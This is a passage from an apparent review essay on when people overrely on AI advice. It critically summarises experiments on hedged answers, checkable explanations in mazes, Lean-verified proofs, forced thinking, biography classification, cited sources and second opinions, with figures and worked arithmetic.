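Ma and colleagues' 2024 experiments used cases close to the 60 per cent example. The AI had low confidence in half the cases, averaging 60 per cent, and was right on six of these ten. The researchers class a right answer with low confidence as a mismatch between confidence and correctness, so six of the ten cases were mismatched even though the AI was perfectly calibrated on them. Across all the mismatched cases, including one where the AI was confident and wrong, people with calibrated self-confidence made significantly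 more errors than people without it. They were going with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, as the rule recommends, and on those cases this led them to wrong answers.

### When "I'm not sure" makes people check

A warning that doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones may still help if it leads people to check for themselves. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

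| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with general hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

The group that saw first-person hedges was significantly more accurate than the group that saw no hedges. General hedges had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. People with no AI did best, but they had the advantage of not seeing AI answers that were wrong half the time.

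Because the hedges were random, people couldn't have used them to tell which answers were wrong, so the gain must have come from distrust or from checking. Distrust alone wouldn't have helped, because the AI was right exactly half the time and rejecting its answers at random would have caused as many wrong decisions as it prevented. Participants without AI used an internet search for 93 per cent of their answers, compared with 19 per cent for those whose AI never hedged. In the first-person group, participants searched 23 per cent of the time when the AI didn't hedge and 34 per cent of the time when it did.

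In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also report people's accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. With a first-person hedge, accuracy fell from 92 to 89 per cent where the AI was right and rose from 44 to 52 per cent where it was wrong. On these figures, a first-person hedge raises overall accuracy if the AI's answer has less than about a 74 per cent chance of being right, and lowers it above that. For general hedges, which reduced accuracy more when the AI was right, the threshold is about 57 per cent.

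An AI that is 60 per cent sure of every hard answer could therefore help a little by putting "I'm not sure" in front of each one. The first-person figures give a rough estimate that accuracy would rise by about one and a half points. But people who saw the same hedge on every hard question might soon stop noticing it. One participant in the first-person group found the system too "non-committal" to trust, and that group was less willing to use it again.

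Users also need some idea of what the uncertainty means. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people could verify a language model's medical answers through links or a search. Several complained that they couldn't tell how the model had arrived at its certainty, while others simply trusted it. Many checked its answers even without information about uncertainty, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. If readers couldn't look up an answer, a hedge would give them a reason to doubt it but no way to find out whether it was right.

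## Explanations that make checking cheap: the maze experiments

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" may prompt people to check an answer, but it doesn't make checking quicker, as a good explanation might. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in five studies with 731 people, using mazes in which an AI could draw the route to its answer. Most earlier experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task.

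### Solve, check or accept

Their account comes from behavioural economics. A person who receives an AI's answer can solve the task alone, check the answer, or accept it. Solving and checking catch mistakes that accepting lets through, but they take effort and accepting doesn't. People weigh this effort against the benefit of catching mistakes, often without being aware of it, and choose the option that seems most worthwhile.

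An invented example shows what this predicts. Suppose a woman earns 50 cents for each maze she gets right, and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting every answer earns her an average of 40 cents a maze, so avoiding the AI's mistakes is worth another 10 cents. She always finds the right exit when she solves a maze herself, and she values her time at 20 cents a minute. If she checks an answer and finds it wrong, which happens one time in five, she has to solve the maze.

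| | Average time | Cost | Worth it for 10 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze: solve it | 12 seconds | 4 cents | Yes |
| Small maze: check a highlighted path | 8.4 seconds | 2.8 cents | Yes |
| Large maze: solve it | 60 seconds | 20 cents | No |
| Large maze: check a highlighted path | 24 seconds | 8 cents | Yes |
| Large maze: check written directions | 72 seconds | 24 cents | No |

In the small maze, a person catches the AI's mistakes with or without a highlighted path, so the path doesn't affect overreliance. In the large maze, they accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, unless it comes with a highlighted path they can check quickly.

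More generally, call the AI's accuracy $p$, the value of a right answer $V$, the cost of checking $k$ and the cost of solving $s$. An explanation reduces overreliance when

$$s > (1-p)V > k + (1-p)s$$

The first part means that solving the task takes more effort than it is worth, so the person would otherwise accept the answer. The second means that checking is worth the effort. Both can hold only if the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. Raising $V$ also makes people more willing to solve or check, so higher pay should reduce overreliance.

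### The mazes

Each maze had one starting point and four possible exits, and participants had to identify the true one. Small mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and large ones 50 by 50. Six people first tried the mazes without AI. The researchers kept a small maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or large one only if at least one failed.

The simulated AI was right 80 per cent of the time at every maze size, close to the 83.5 per cent that people averaged in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback but got none during the test, so that their opinion of the AI would stay steady.

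Some participants saw only the exit the AI had chosen. Others also saw a highlighted path leading to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every accepted wrong answer from the AI as overreliance, however the person arrived at it. Someone guessing at random would therefore have had an overreliance rate of 25 per cent.

### The highlighted path

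The first study had 340 participants. Half did 30 small and medium mazes, and the other half did 15 large ones. Without a highlighted path, people accepted many more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. Overreliance was highest in the large mazes, although the formal test compared only small and medium.

| Maze | Reduction in overreliance with a highlighted path | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
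| 10 by 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 by 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 by 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

These figures are almost certainly log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. They can't be percentage points, because a few hundred decisions could not produce such narrow intervals. On the log-odds scale, a reduction of 1.74 divides the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 5.7. With a highlighted path, someone who would otherwise accept half of the AI's wrong answers to large mazes would accept about 15 per cent of them (interval 6 to 29 per cent).

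In an exploratory analysis, the path also made people more accurate in the large mazes. This suggests that it did more than make them suspicious of the AI. The AI was right four times out of five, so general suspicion would have led people to reject many correct answers.

The evidence that the path helps more as mazes get larger is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues count the small-maze result as support for their prediction of no effect, but its interval is wide enough to include the effect they found in large mazes. The medium and large results are also too imprecise to tell apart. The difference between them is 0.82, with a roughly calculated interval of −0.7 to 2.3. The prediction is more plausible if the effect is measured in mistakes avoided, because people accepted few wrong answers in small mazes and the path had few to prevent.

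### Directions, colours and pay

In the second study, 170 new participants got the AI's route as written directions ("left, up, right, up…"). They accepted more wrong answers than the people who had seen highlighted paths. The difference was 1.63 on the same scale in both medium and large mazes. An exploratory comparison found no difference between written directions and no explanation.

This fits the cost-benefit account, because following a long list of turns is about as much work as solving the maze. The directions didn't increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust an AI more. But the researchers recruited this group after the first study instead of randomly assigning people to the two kinds of explanation, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

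The third study tested explanations designed to make mistakes in large mazes as obvious as possible. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped when it hit a wall. They accepted fewer wrong answers than people with no explanation, but not clearly fewer than people who saw the whole path. For another 15, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. If each saw three wrong answers, that is only 45 decisions, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be about 6 per cent.

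Zero is an impressive result, but a system that can colour a path blue when it crosses a wall can also detect that its own answer is bad, so it could look for another exit. It is reassuring that the blue path leads people to reject an answer when they can see that it is wrong, but it doesn't help with mistakes the system cannot detect.

In the fourth study, 114 people did large mazes for one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher pay reduced overreliance by 0.93 (interval 0.41 to 1.46), enough to lower a 50 per cent rate of accepting wrong answers to about 28 per cent. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance, by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36). This makes the first study's main result more convincing, because people in that study earned a flat $4 whether they were right or wrong and so had little financial reason to check anything.

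The last study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Its 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The study raised or lowered the second offer after each choice to find the point at which they had no preference. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People therefore seem to recognise when an explanation will save them work, as the account requires.

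### How many tasks are like mazes?

The explanations in the maze experiments were unusually good because they showed a path that proved every right answer and contained a visible flaw for every wrong one, whereas most real explanations do neither.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments, including the maze experiments. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published.

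A small change to the maze task could remove the benefit of explanations. Fok and Weld imagine asking which of three exits has the shortest route from the start. If the AI drew a path to one exit, the person could see that it crossed no walls, but not whether another exit was closer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest path to all three exits would. Even then, the person would have to trust that each path was the shortest one to its exit.

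Vasconcelos and colleagues turned to mazes after a more ordinary task failed to show the effect they expected. They had earlier registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The easy passages were one paragraph long and the hard ones five. The researchers stopped both studies early because there didn't seem to be a large effect, and they did not report the figures. They think five paragraphs were too easy to skim. This is plausible, and many participants did describe skimming or searching the text.

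Vasconcelos says in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few ways to explain an answer that make checking it much less work than doing the task, and that "maybe we need to build some."

The mazes also varied only effort difficulty, so the results say little about tasks on which careful people still disagree.

The studies also could not test whether reliance tracks accuracy, because the AI was equally accurate at every maze size. People working alone do worse in large mazes, so it made sense for them to rely on the AI more there. That would change if the AI got worse as the mazes grew. In the invented example, if the AI were right only half the time in large mazes, avoiding its mistakes would be worth 25 cents instead of 10. The woman should then solve large mazes herself even without a highlighted path, but only if she had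 noticed the AI getting worse.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics now provides real answers that are very hard to find but much easier to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. About 45 per cent came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to what such a check is worth. The reader doesn't have to judge whether the argument sounds convincing, because Lean rejects the proof if a step doesn't follow, just as a wall blocks a wrong path through a maze.

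A person still has to check that the statement proved in Lean is the intended one. Xena gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The coded version is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. An expert would notice this quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. For about 38 of OpenAI's results, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

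The same month, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false, although he had not verified the proof himself. He could rely on Lean and also on the proofs that others had already posted. Lean can't check whether the coded statement matches the intended result, so Szeider compared the two in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that the coded statement was correct, though it gave a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem.

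### Habit or choice?

If overreliance is a choice, making an AI's answers easier to check should reduce it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, see overreliance more as a mental habit. They argue that people rarely analyse each of an AI's answers and instead rely on a general impression of how competent it is. A clearer explanation won't help someone who doesn't think about it, so the researchers tried forcing people to think.

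The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

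| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced thinking | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forced thinking reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that people also rejected more of the AI's right suggestions. The averages imply that they accepted about 72 per cent of right suggestions when they saw them immediately and 67 per cent when they had to think first. Discrimination, the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong suggestions, therefore rose from about 8 points to 19, which is a real improvement but still poor.

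People rated the forced-thinking designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forced thinking mainly benefited people who enjoy mental effort. This is true of the whole task, including choosing the best replacement, but the difference was small for picking the ingredient to replace. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking raised accuracy on that step from 8 to 29 per cent among people who enjoy mental effort and from 9 to 26 per cent among the rest.

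The cost-benefit account can also explain these results. When people have to wait 30 seconds, accepting the AI's answer takes time, and people who have to answer first have already done the work that accepting would have saved them. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forced thinking this way, so the experiment can't show which view is right. Their pay study is better evidence that reliance is a choice, because the same people relied on the AI less when a right answer paid more, which wouldn't happen if reliance were a fixed habit.

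The results on the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed are harder for the cost-benefit account to explain. The questions come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which reports experiments with 1,626 users. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, and some also saw explanations, either words highlighted in a review or a short argument for an LSAT answer.

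People and the AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations brought no measurable further improvement. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they were right 89 per cent of the time when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations generally helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The exception was book reviews, where the AI mostly erred on reviews that people found easy, and explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5 per cent on the reviews it got wrong.

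Bansal and colleagues also tried presenting an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. In the reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 low-confidence items, so it made sense to encourage doubt there. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. When they doubted the AI's answer, they still had to find a better one, and the AI was already right on 18 of the 25.

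Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the reviews were too easy for explanations to save much work, and that the LSAT arguments were too hard to check. The second point has some support. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI, only 2 per cent of those for the LSAT mentioned using explanations to check its reasoning.

The cost-benefit account predicts that people will ignore an explanation that is too much work to check, as they seem to have done with the written directions. But it doesn't predict that they will accept more wrong answers, as they did with the LSAT arguments, probably because the arguments were persuasive. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every option, right or wrong, in the same tone and at a similar length, so a wrong answer looked as well supported as a right one. In the mazes, by contrast, a wrong path visibly crossed a wall.

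People may fail to check even when checking is easy, as the lawyers who submitted invented citations did. In Biswas's simulation, making checking easier didn't prevent widespread overreliance, because users still copied others they saw accepting answers unchecked. Making checking visible to others worked better. These results depend on how strongly the simulated users are assumed to copy one another, which would have to be measured with real data.

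*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Although 87 per cent used a tool at least once, some people who trusted chatbots accepted answers without checking, and some used the chatbot itself to check. People also agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when it was wrong. Warmth doesn't make an answer harder to look up, so the effort of checking can't explain that difference.

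## Explanations when the answer is unclear: the biography experiment

The mazes were hard because they took effort. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations also help when a decision is hard because it is ambiguous, as when a doctor thinks a scan could show either of two diseases.

### Naming the profession

Participants read short biographies from the internet and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple AI's answer, based on the words in the text, appeared above each biography. Of the 200 participants, 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the AI's answer.

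Participants first classified nine biographies without AI, then 19 with it. The AI was right about 14 of the 19, or 73.7 per cent, but participants weren't told this and got no feedback. The AI had misclassified the first nine biographies as well as five of the 19. These 14 were split at random for each participant, so Zhang and colleagues could compare how people classified the same biographies with and without the AI.

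They used the answers people gave alone to score each biography's difficulty:

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

Here $a$ is the share of people who chose the most common answer. If everyone chose the same profession, $a$ is 1 and the difficulty is 0. With five professions to choose from, $a$ can't fall below 0.2, which gives a difficulty of 1. If 60 per cent chose the most common answer, the difficulty is 1 − 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The researchers first tried asking participants to rate the difficulty of each decision, but the ratings drifted and the question distracted people from the task.

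The score measures how much people disagree, not how often they are wrong, so a biography that 95 per cent of people get wrong in the same way counts as easy. An even split between two professions scores 0.625, and a biography can score higher only if people are divided among three or more. The highest score in the experiment was 0.66 (0.61 in the paper's appendix), so the hardest biographies were about as hard as an even split between two professions.

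### Highlights helped less as difficulty rose

People accepted the AI's wrong answers much more often as difficulty rose. The effect of the highlights also depended on difficulty (p = 0.039). According to the paper's statistical model, highlights cut the odds of accepting the wrong answer by a little over 60 per cent on the easiest biography. The benefit disappeared at a difficulty score of about 0.5. Above that, people who saw highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

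The researchers also grouped the biographies into three levels. This table shows their estimates converted into the percentage of people who chose the AI's wrong answer.

| | Easy (3 biographies) | Medium (8) | Hard (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 26% | 51% |
| AI's answer | 21% | 48% | 74% |
| AI's answer with highlights | 13% | 43% | 77% |

The AI misled people even on easy decisions. Zhang and colleagues had expected highlights to make no difference there, because people could make those decisions themselves. In one of the easy biographies, the AI called a woman a professor, although she had a degree in elementary education and began her career at an elementary school.

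The evidence is weaker for accuracy. People who reject the AI's wrong answer can still choose one of three other wrong professions. Highlights again seemed to help more on easy biographies, but this pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). On hard biographies, people were right 34 per cent of the time on their own, 18 per cent with the AI's answer, and 20 per cent with both the answer and highlights.

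### Mistakes people would have made anyway

Zhang and colleagues counted every accepted wrong answer from the AI as overreliance. Without highlights, the overreliance rate rose by 53 percentage points from easy biographies to hard ones. But the share of people who chose the same wrong answers without any AI also rose, by 47 points. Seeing the AI's answer increased the share choosing it by 17 points on easy biographies and by 22 on both medium and hard ones, so most of the rise in overreliance came from the biographies getting harder.

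The researchers had tried to prevent this. They asked 12 volunteers to classify the candidate biographies and dropped any for which the most common answer matched the AI's mistake. But 12 people were too few to catch every such biography. Across the three hard biographies, 51 per cent of the main participants chose the AI's wrong answer when working alone, so a majority must have chosen it on at least one of them.

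The researchers also tested whether highlights changed how far the AI's answer pulled people from this unaided baseline. They found no significant difference on easy, medium or hard biographies (p = 0.141, 0.21 and 0.585). Since both groups are compared with the same baseline, this is effectively a direct comparison of highlights and no highlights. The claim that highlights help on easy decisions is therefore based on the trend across all 14 biographies, not on a clear result for the easy ones.

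Fourteen biographies is a small sample for establishing a trend. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for quirks of particular biographies, so the p-value of 0.039 is little guide to what would happen with a different set. Some of the biographies did have quirks. For example, one of the hard ones describes a woman with a doctorate in organisational behaviour who was a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The AI said she was a professor, but the dataset lists her as a psychologist. Accepting the AI's answer here counts as overreliance, even though it seems reasonable.

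The experiment also can't show whether highlights helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or just made them warier in general, because Zhang and colleagues analysed only the biographies that the AI got wrong. Each participant also judged 14 right answers, so the data needed to check this should exist.

### Why a path helps more than a highlight

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer is not enough, and it is not strictly necessary either, because people can use a sound proof even if the AI reached its answer another way.

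The paper illustrates this with two explanations that look the same. One AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source, so the reader needs to check nothing else. Another AI says that a film review is positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does praise the effects but ends in disappointment, which a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss.

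In the film review example, the AI makes a mistake for a plausible reason. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and its explanation may then lead someone to reject a right answer. Even if the person isn't misled, they still have to solve the problem from scratch.

Verification also depends on what the person knows. Fok and Weld draw on older research on group problem-solving, which found that a member with the right answer can persuade the others if the others know enough to recognise it. Everyone who does a maze knows that a path can't cross a wall. This rule applies equally in large and small mazes, so a highlighted path remains useful even when the person doesn't know which exit is right.

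The biographies had no such rule. Suppose the AI calls the elementary-school teacher a professor and highlights "University" and "master's degree" (these highlights are invented). The reader knows what she does for a living, so the AI's reasons look poor. Another biography, the hardest of the 14, describes a movement therapist whose centre helps children with learning difficulties. The AI's answer was psychologist, but the dataset's label is teacher. Highlights on "therapist" and "learning difficulties" would look like good reasons, and the reader has no firm answer to compare them with.

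This account is close to the one Zhang and colleagues give. It fits both experiments, as well as the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Participants earned only a penny for each right answer, so higher pay might have made them read the easy biographies more carefully, but no amount of reading would have settled the answer for the hard ones.

However, Zhang and colleagues inferred from the results whether people could verify the answers, rather than measuring it. It is also odd that people who already know the answer would need an explanation to reject a wrong one. Perhaps some participants glanced at the AI's answer and barely read the biography, and the highlights drew them back to the text. In that case, highlighting random words might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test that.

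An optional exit survey, which 91 people answered, gives this alternative some support. Among people who had rejected a wrong answer, those who saw highlights said they had given slightly more serious thought to accepting it than those who saw none (p = 0.06). That would be surprising if the highlights had exposed the AI's mistakes.

### Knowing the subject

If people need knowledge to use an explanation, the same explanation should work better on familiar subjects. Wang and Yin (2021) compared two tasks in *Are Explanations Helpful?*. In one, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

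Participants made 32 predictions, each once before and once after seeing the AI's prediction. They saw one of four kinds of explanation, or none. Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the AI, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. In the reoffending task, the most successful explanation showed how much each fact had pushed the prediction one way or the other. In the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims. A follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that the same kind of explanation still did better on the familiar task when the AI was more complex.

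These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of Fok and Weld's argument, because nobody can verify a prediction about reoffending from a defendant's file. But a person who knows the subject may notice that the AI has relied on something irrelevant. Fok and Weld allow for this, and say that a doctor should worry if an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They think such obvious flaws are rare. In their comparison of earlier studies, Wang and Yin's participants working with the AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone on either task.

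The comparison is also only a rough test of knowledge, because most people have opinions about crime but may not be able to predict it, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (2024), Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues kept the task the same and let its difficulty vary. In their laboratory, 34 people identified objects in noisy photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. In half the trials, a heatmap showed which parts of the photograph had most influenced the AI. The researchers used recordings of brain activity to classify each decision as low or high in mental workload, because a photograph that is hard for one person may be easy for another.

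When workload was low, people with the AI's help were more accurate than people or the AI alone. When workload was high, they were much more likely to switch to the AI's wrong answers, and they ended up less accurate than the AI. Heatmaps made no significant difference at either workload. The researchers note that a heatmap often covers a sensible part of the photograph even when the AI has misidentified the object.

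The overreliance measure somewhat exaggerates the effect of workload. Switching from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer counted as overreliance, but keeping one's own wrong answer didn't count at all. People start with more wrong answers on hard photographs, so measured overreliance would rise even if they switched just as readily. But the odds of resisting the AI's wrong answer fell by about 90 per cent, which is probably too much for this to explain fully.

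Both of these 2024 papers suggest giving people information about the decision instead of about the AI. For example, an earlier system cited published research with its medical advice. Doctors similarly consult research when they check a colleague's suggestion.

### Sources and contradictions

Chatbots can do something similar by linking to their sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Some of the chatbot's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

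The researchers used only hard questions, choosing 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the experiment can't show whether explanations work differently on easy questions. Unlike the unclear biographies, these questions had answers that people could look up.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
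| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

When people saw only the chatbot's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions on which most people's hunches were wrong. Explanations made people accept more of both. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

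Even with this improvement, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 60 per cent of the time, those who saw both sources and explanations would have got about 57 per cent of the questions right, compared with 60 per cent if they had accepted every answer.

One reason is that most participants, 189 of 308, never clicked a link to a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked also took about two minutes instead of one. They may have been more careful anyway, since people chose whether to click. The links in the experiment were relevant and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that real chatbots often cite sources that are inaccurate or don't support their answers.

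Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the chatbot said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70 per cent of the answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent.

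The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, and there were only three, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. But the contradictions were about as easy to check as a path that goes through a wall. Anyone who noticed that 213 is about half of 430 could have rejected the answer about Brazil without clicking anything.

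## Second opinions: the film-review experiments

When two advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement is a warning, like a contradiction within a single answer. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested whether second opinions help people decide when to follow an AI.

In all three experiments, people judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. The correct answer came from the reviewer's star rating for the film. An AI gave a verdict on every review and was right about 15 of them. In a pilot study, 34 people working alone averaged 64 per cent, so a typical participant would have done better by accepting all the AI's verdicts.

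The second opinions came from nine of those 34 people. Three had agreed with the AI on an average of 77 per cent of the reviews, three on 50 per cent and three on 30 per cent.

### Always showing a second opinion

The first experiment had 428 participants. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw a verdict from a high-, medium- or low-agreement peer. Lu and colleagues counted it as overreliance whenever a participant accepted a wrong verdict.

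With high-agreement peers, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by six. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller percentage change affected more reviews. Over 20 reviews, the average participant accepted about 0.6 fewer wrong verdicts and rejected about 0.9 more right ones. With low-agreement peers, both changes were larger, at roughly 20 and 10 points judging by the reported effect sizes. None of the second opinions changed accuracy significantly.

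If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, a high-agreement second opinion would raise their accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 66 per cent of the time. Second opinions might therefore be most useful on hard questions, where the AI is often less accurate. But people may respond differently when a question is hard, and these experiments can't show whether they do. Lu and colleagues split the reviews by whether the AI was right, not by difficulty. Their pilot study recorded how people did on each review on their own, so the reviews could still be split into easy and hard, but each group would contain only two or three of the AI's five wrong verdicts.

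Participants reacted to disagreement without working out who was wrong. When a high-agreement peer contradicted the AI, the odds that a participant followed the AI fell by about 70 per cent if the AI was right and about 68 per cent if it was wrong.

People spent five to eight seconds on each review, which is not enough time to read 280 to 300 words, so they can hardly have tried to work out the answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this is more like paid data labelling than a high-stakes decision.

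In the second experiment, with 516 new participants, the researchers told some people that the second opinion came from another person and others that it came from another AI. Underreliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, overreliance fell in three of them, and accuracy fell significantly in two. The stated source did not significantly affect any of these measures.

However, the opinions attributed to another AI were the same human judgments with a different label. The experiment shows that the label mattered little. It doesn't show that a real second AI would have had the same effect, since a real one might share more of the first AI's mistakes than a person would.

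### Letting people ask for one

People might do better if they saw a second opinion only when they doubted the AI. In the third experiment, which had 336 participants, two groups had to click a button to see a second opinion. Only 31 people (34 per cent) in the high-agreement group and 44 (39 per cent) in the low-agreement group clicked it at least once.

Those who asked for a second opinion were only slightly more likely to do so when the AI was wrong. In the high-agreement group, they requested one on 51 per cent of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47 per cent of those it got right.

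The 31 people who asked for high-agreement opinions had the best result of the three experiments. They accepted 47 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61 per cent for people of similar background who had no second opinions. Their accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the other group, but the difference could be due to chance. Underreliance didn't rise significantly and, judging by the accuracy figures, stayed at about 20 per cent. People who asked for low-agreement opinions also overrelied less, but they underrelied more.

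This is weak evidence because these 31 people chose to click the button. Lu and colleagues matched them with others on age, education and a short test of reflective thinking, among other traits. But the 31 may already have doubted the AI more, which could explain both why they clicked and why they accepted fewer of its wrong verdicts. The statistical test also seems to treat each person's decisions as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Comparing everyone who had the button with everyone who didn't avoids the self-selection. In that comparison, underreliance was higher with the button, overreliance wasn't significantly lower, and accuracy was about the same.

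### What a disagreement is worth

Simple arithmetic shows why second opinions may disappoint on hard questions. Suppose an AI and a second adviser answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2p(1-p)$$

The table works this out for 400 questions.

| | Both 95% accurate | Both 60% accurate |
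|---|---|---|
| Both right | 361 | 144 |
| Only the AI right | 19 | 96 |
| Only the second adviser right | 19 | 96 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 64 |
| **Share of questions with a disagreement** | 9.5% | 48% |
| **Share of the AI's errors that disagreement flags** | 95% | 60% |
| **Chance that the AI is wrong when they disagree** | 50% | 50% |
| **Chance that the AI is wrong when they agree** | 0.3% | 31% |

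On the easy questions, a person can accept the answer whenever the advisers agree and look closely at the 38 where they disagree. On the hard questions, the same approach means looking closely at 192 and still accepting 64 wrong answers because the advisers agree on them.

Either way, the AI is wrong on only half of the flagged questions, so rejecting its answer every time the advisers disagree gains nothing. To do better, the person has to settle the disputes more accurately than a coin toss would. Suppose the person is as accurate as the advisers and makes independent mistakes. On the easy questions, settling 38 disputes gives about 17 more right answers than always following the AI, or about one for every two disputes. On the hard questions, settling 192 disputes gives about 19 more, or about one for every ten.

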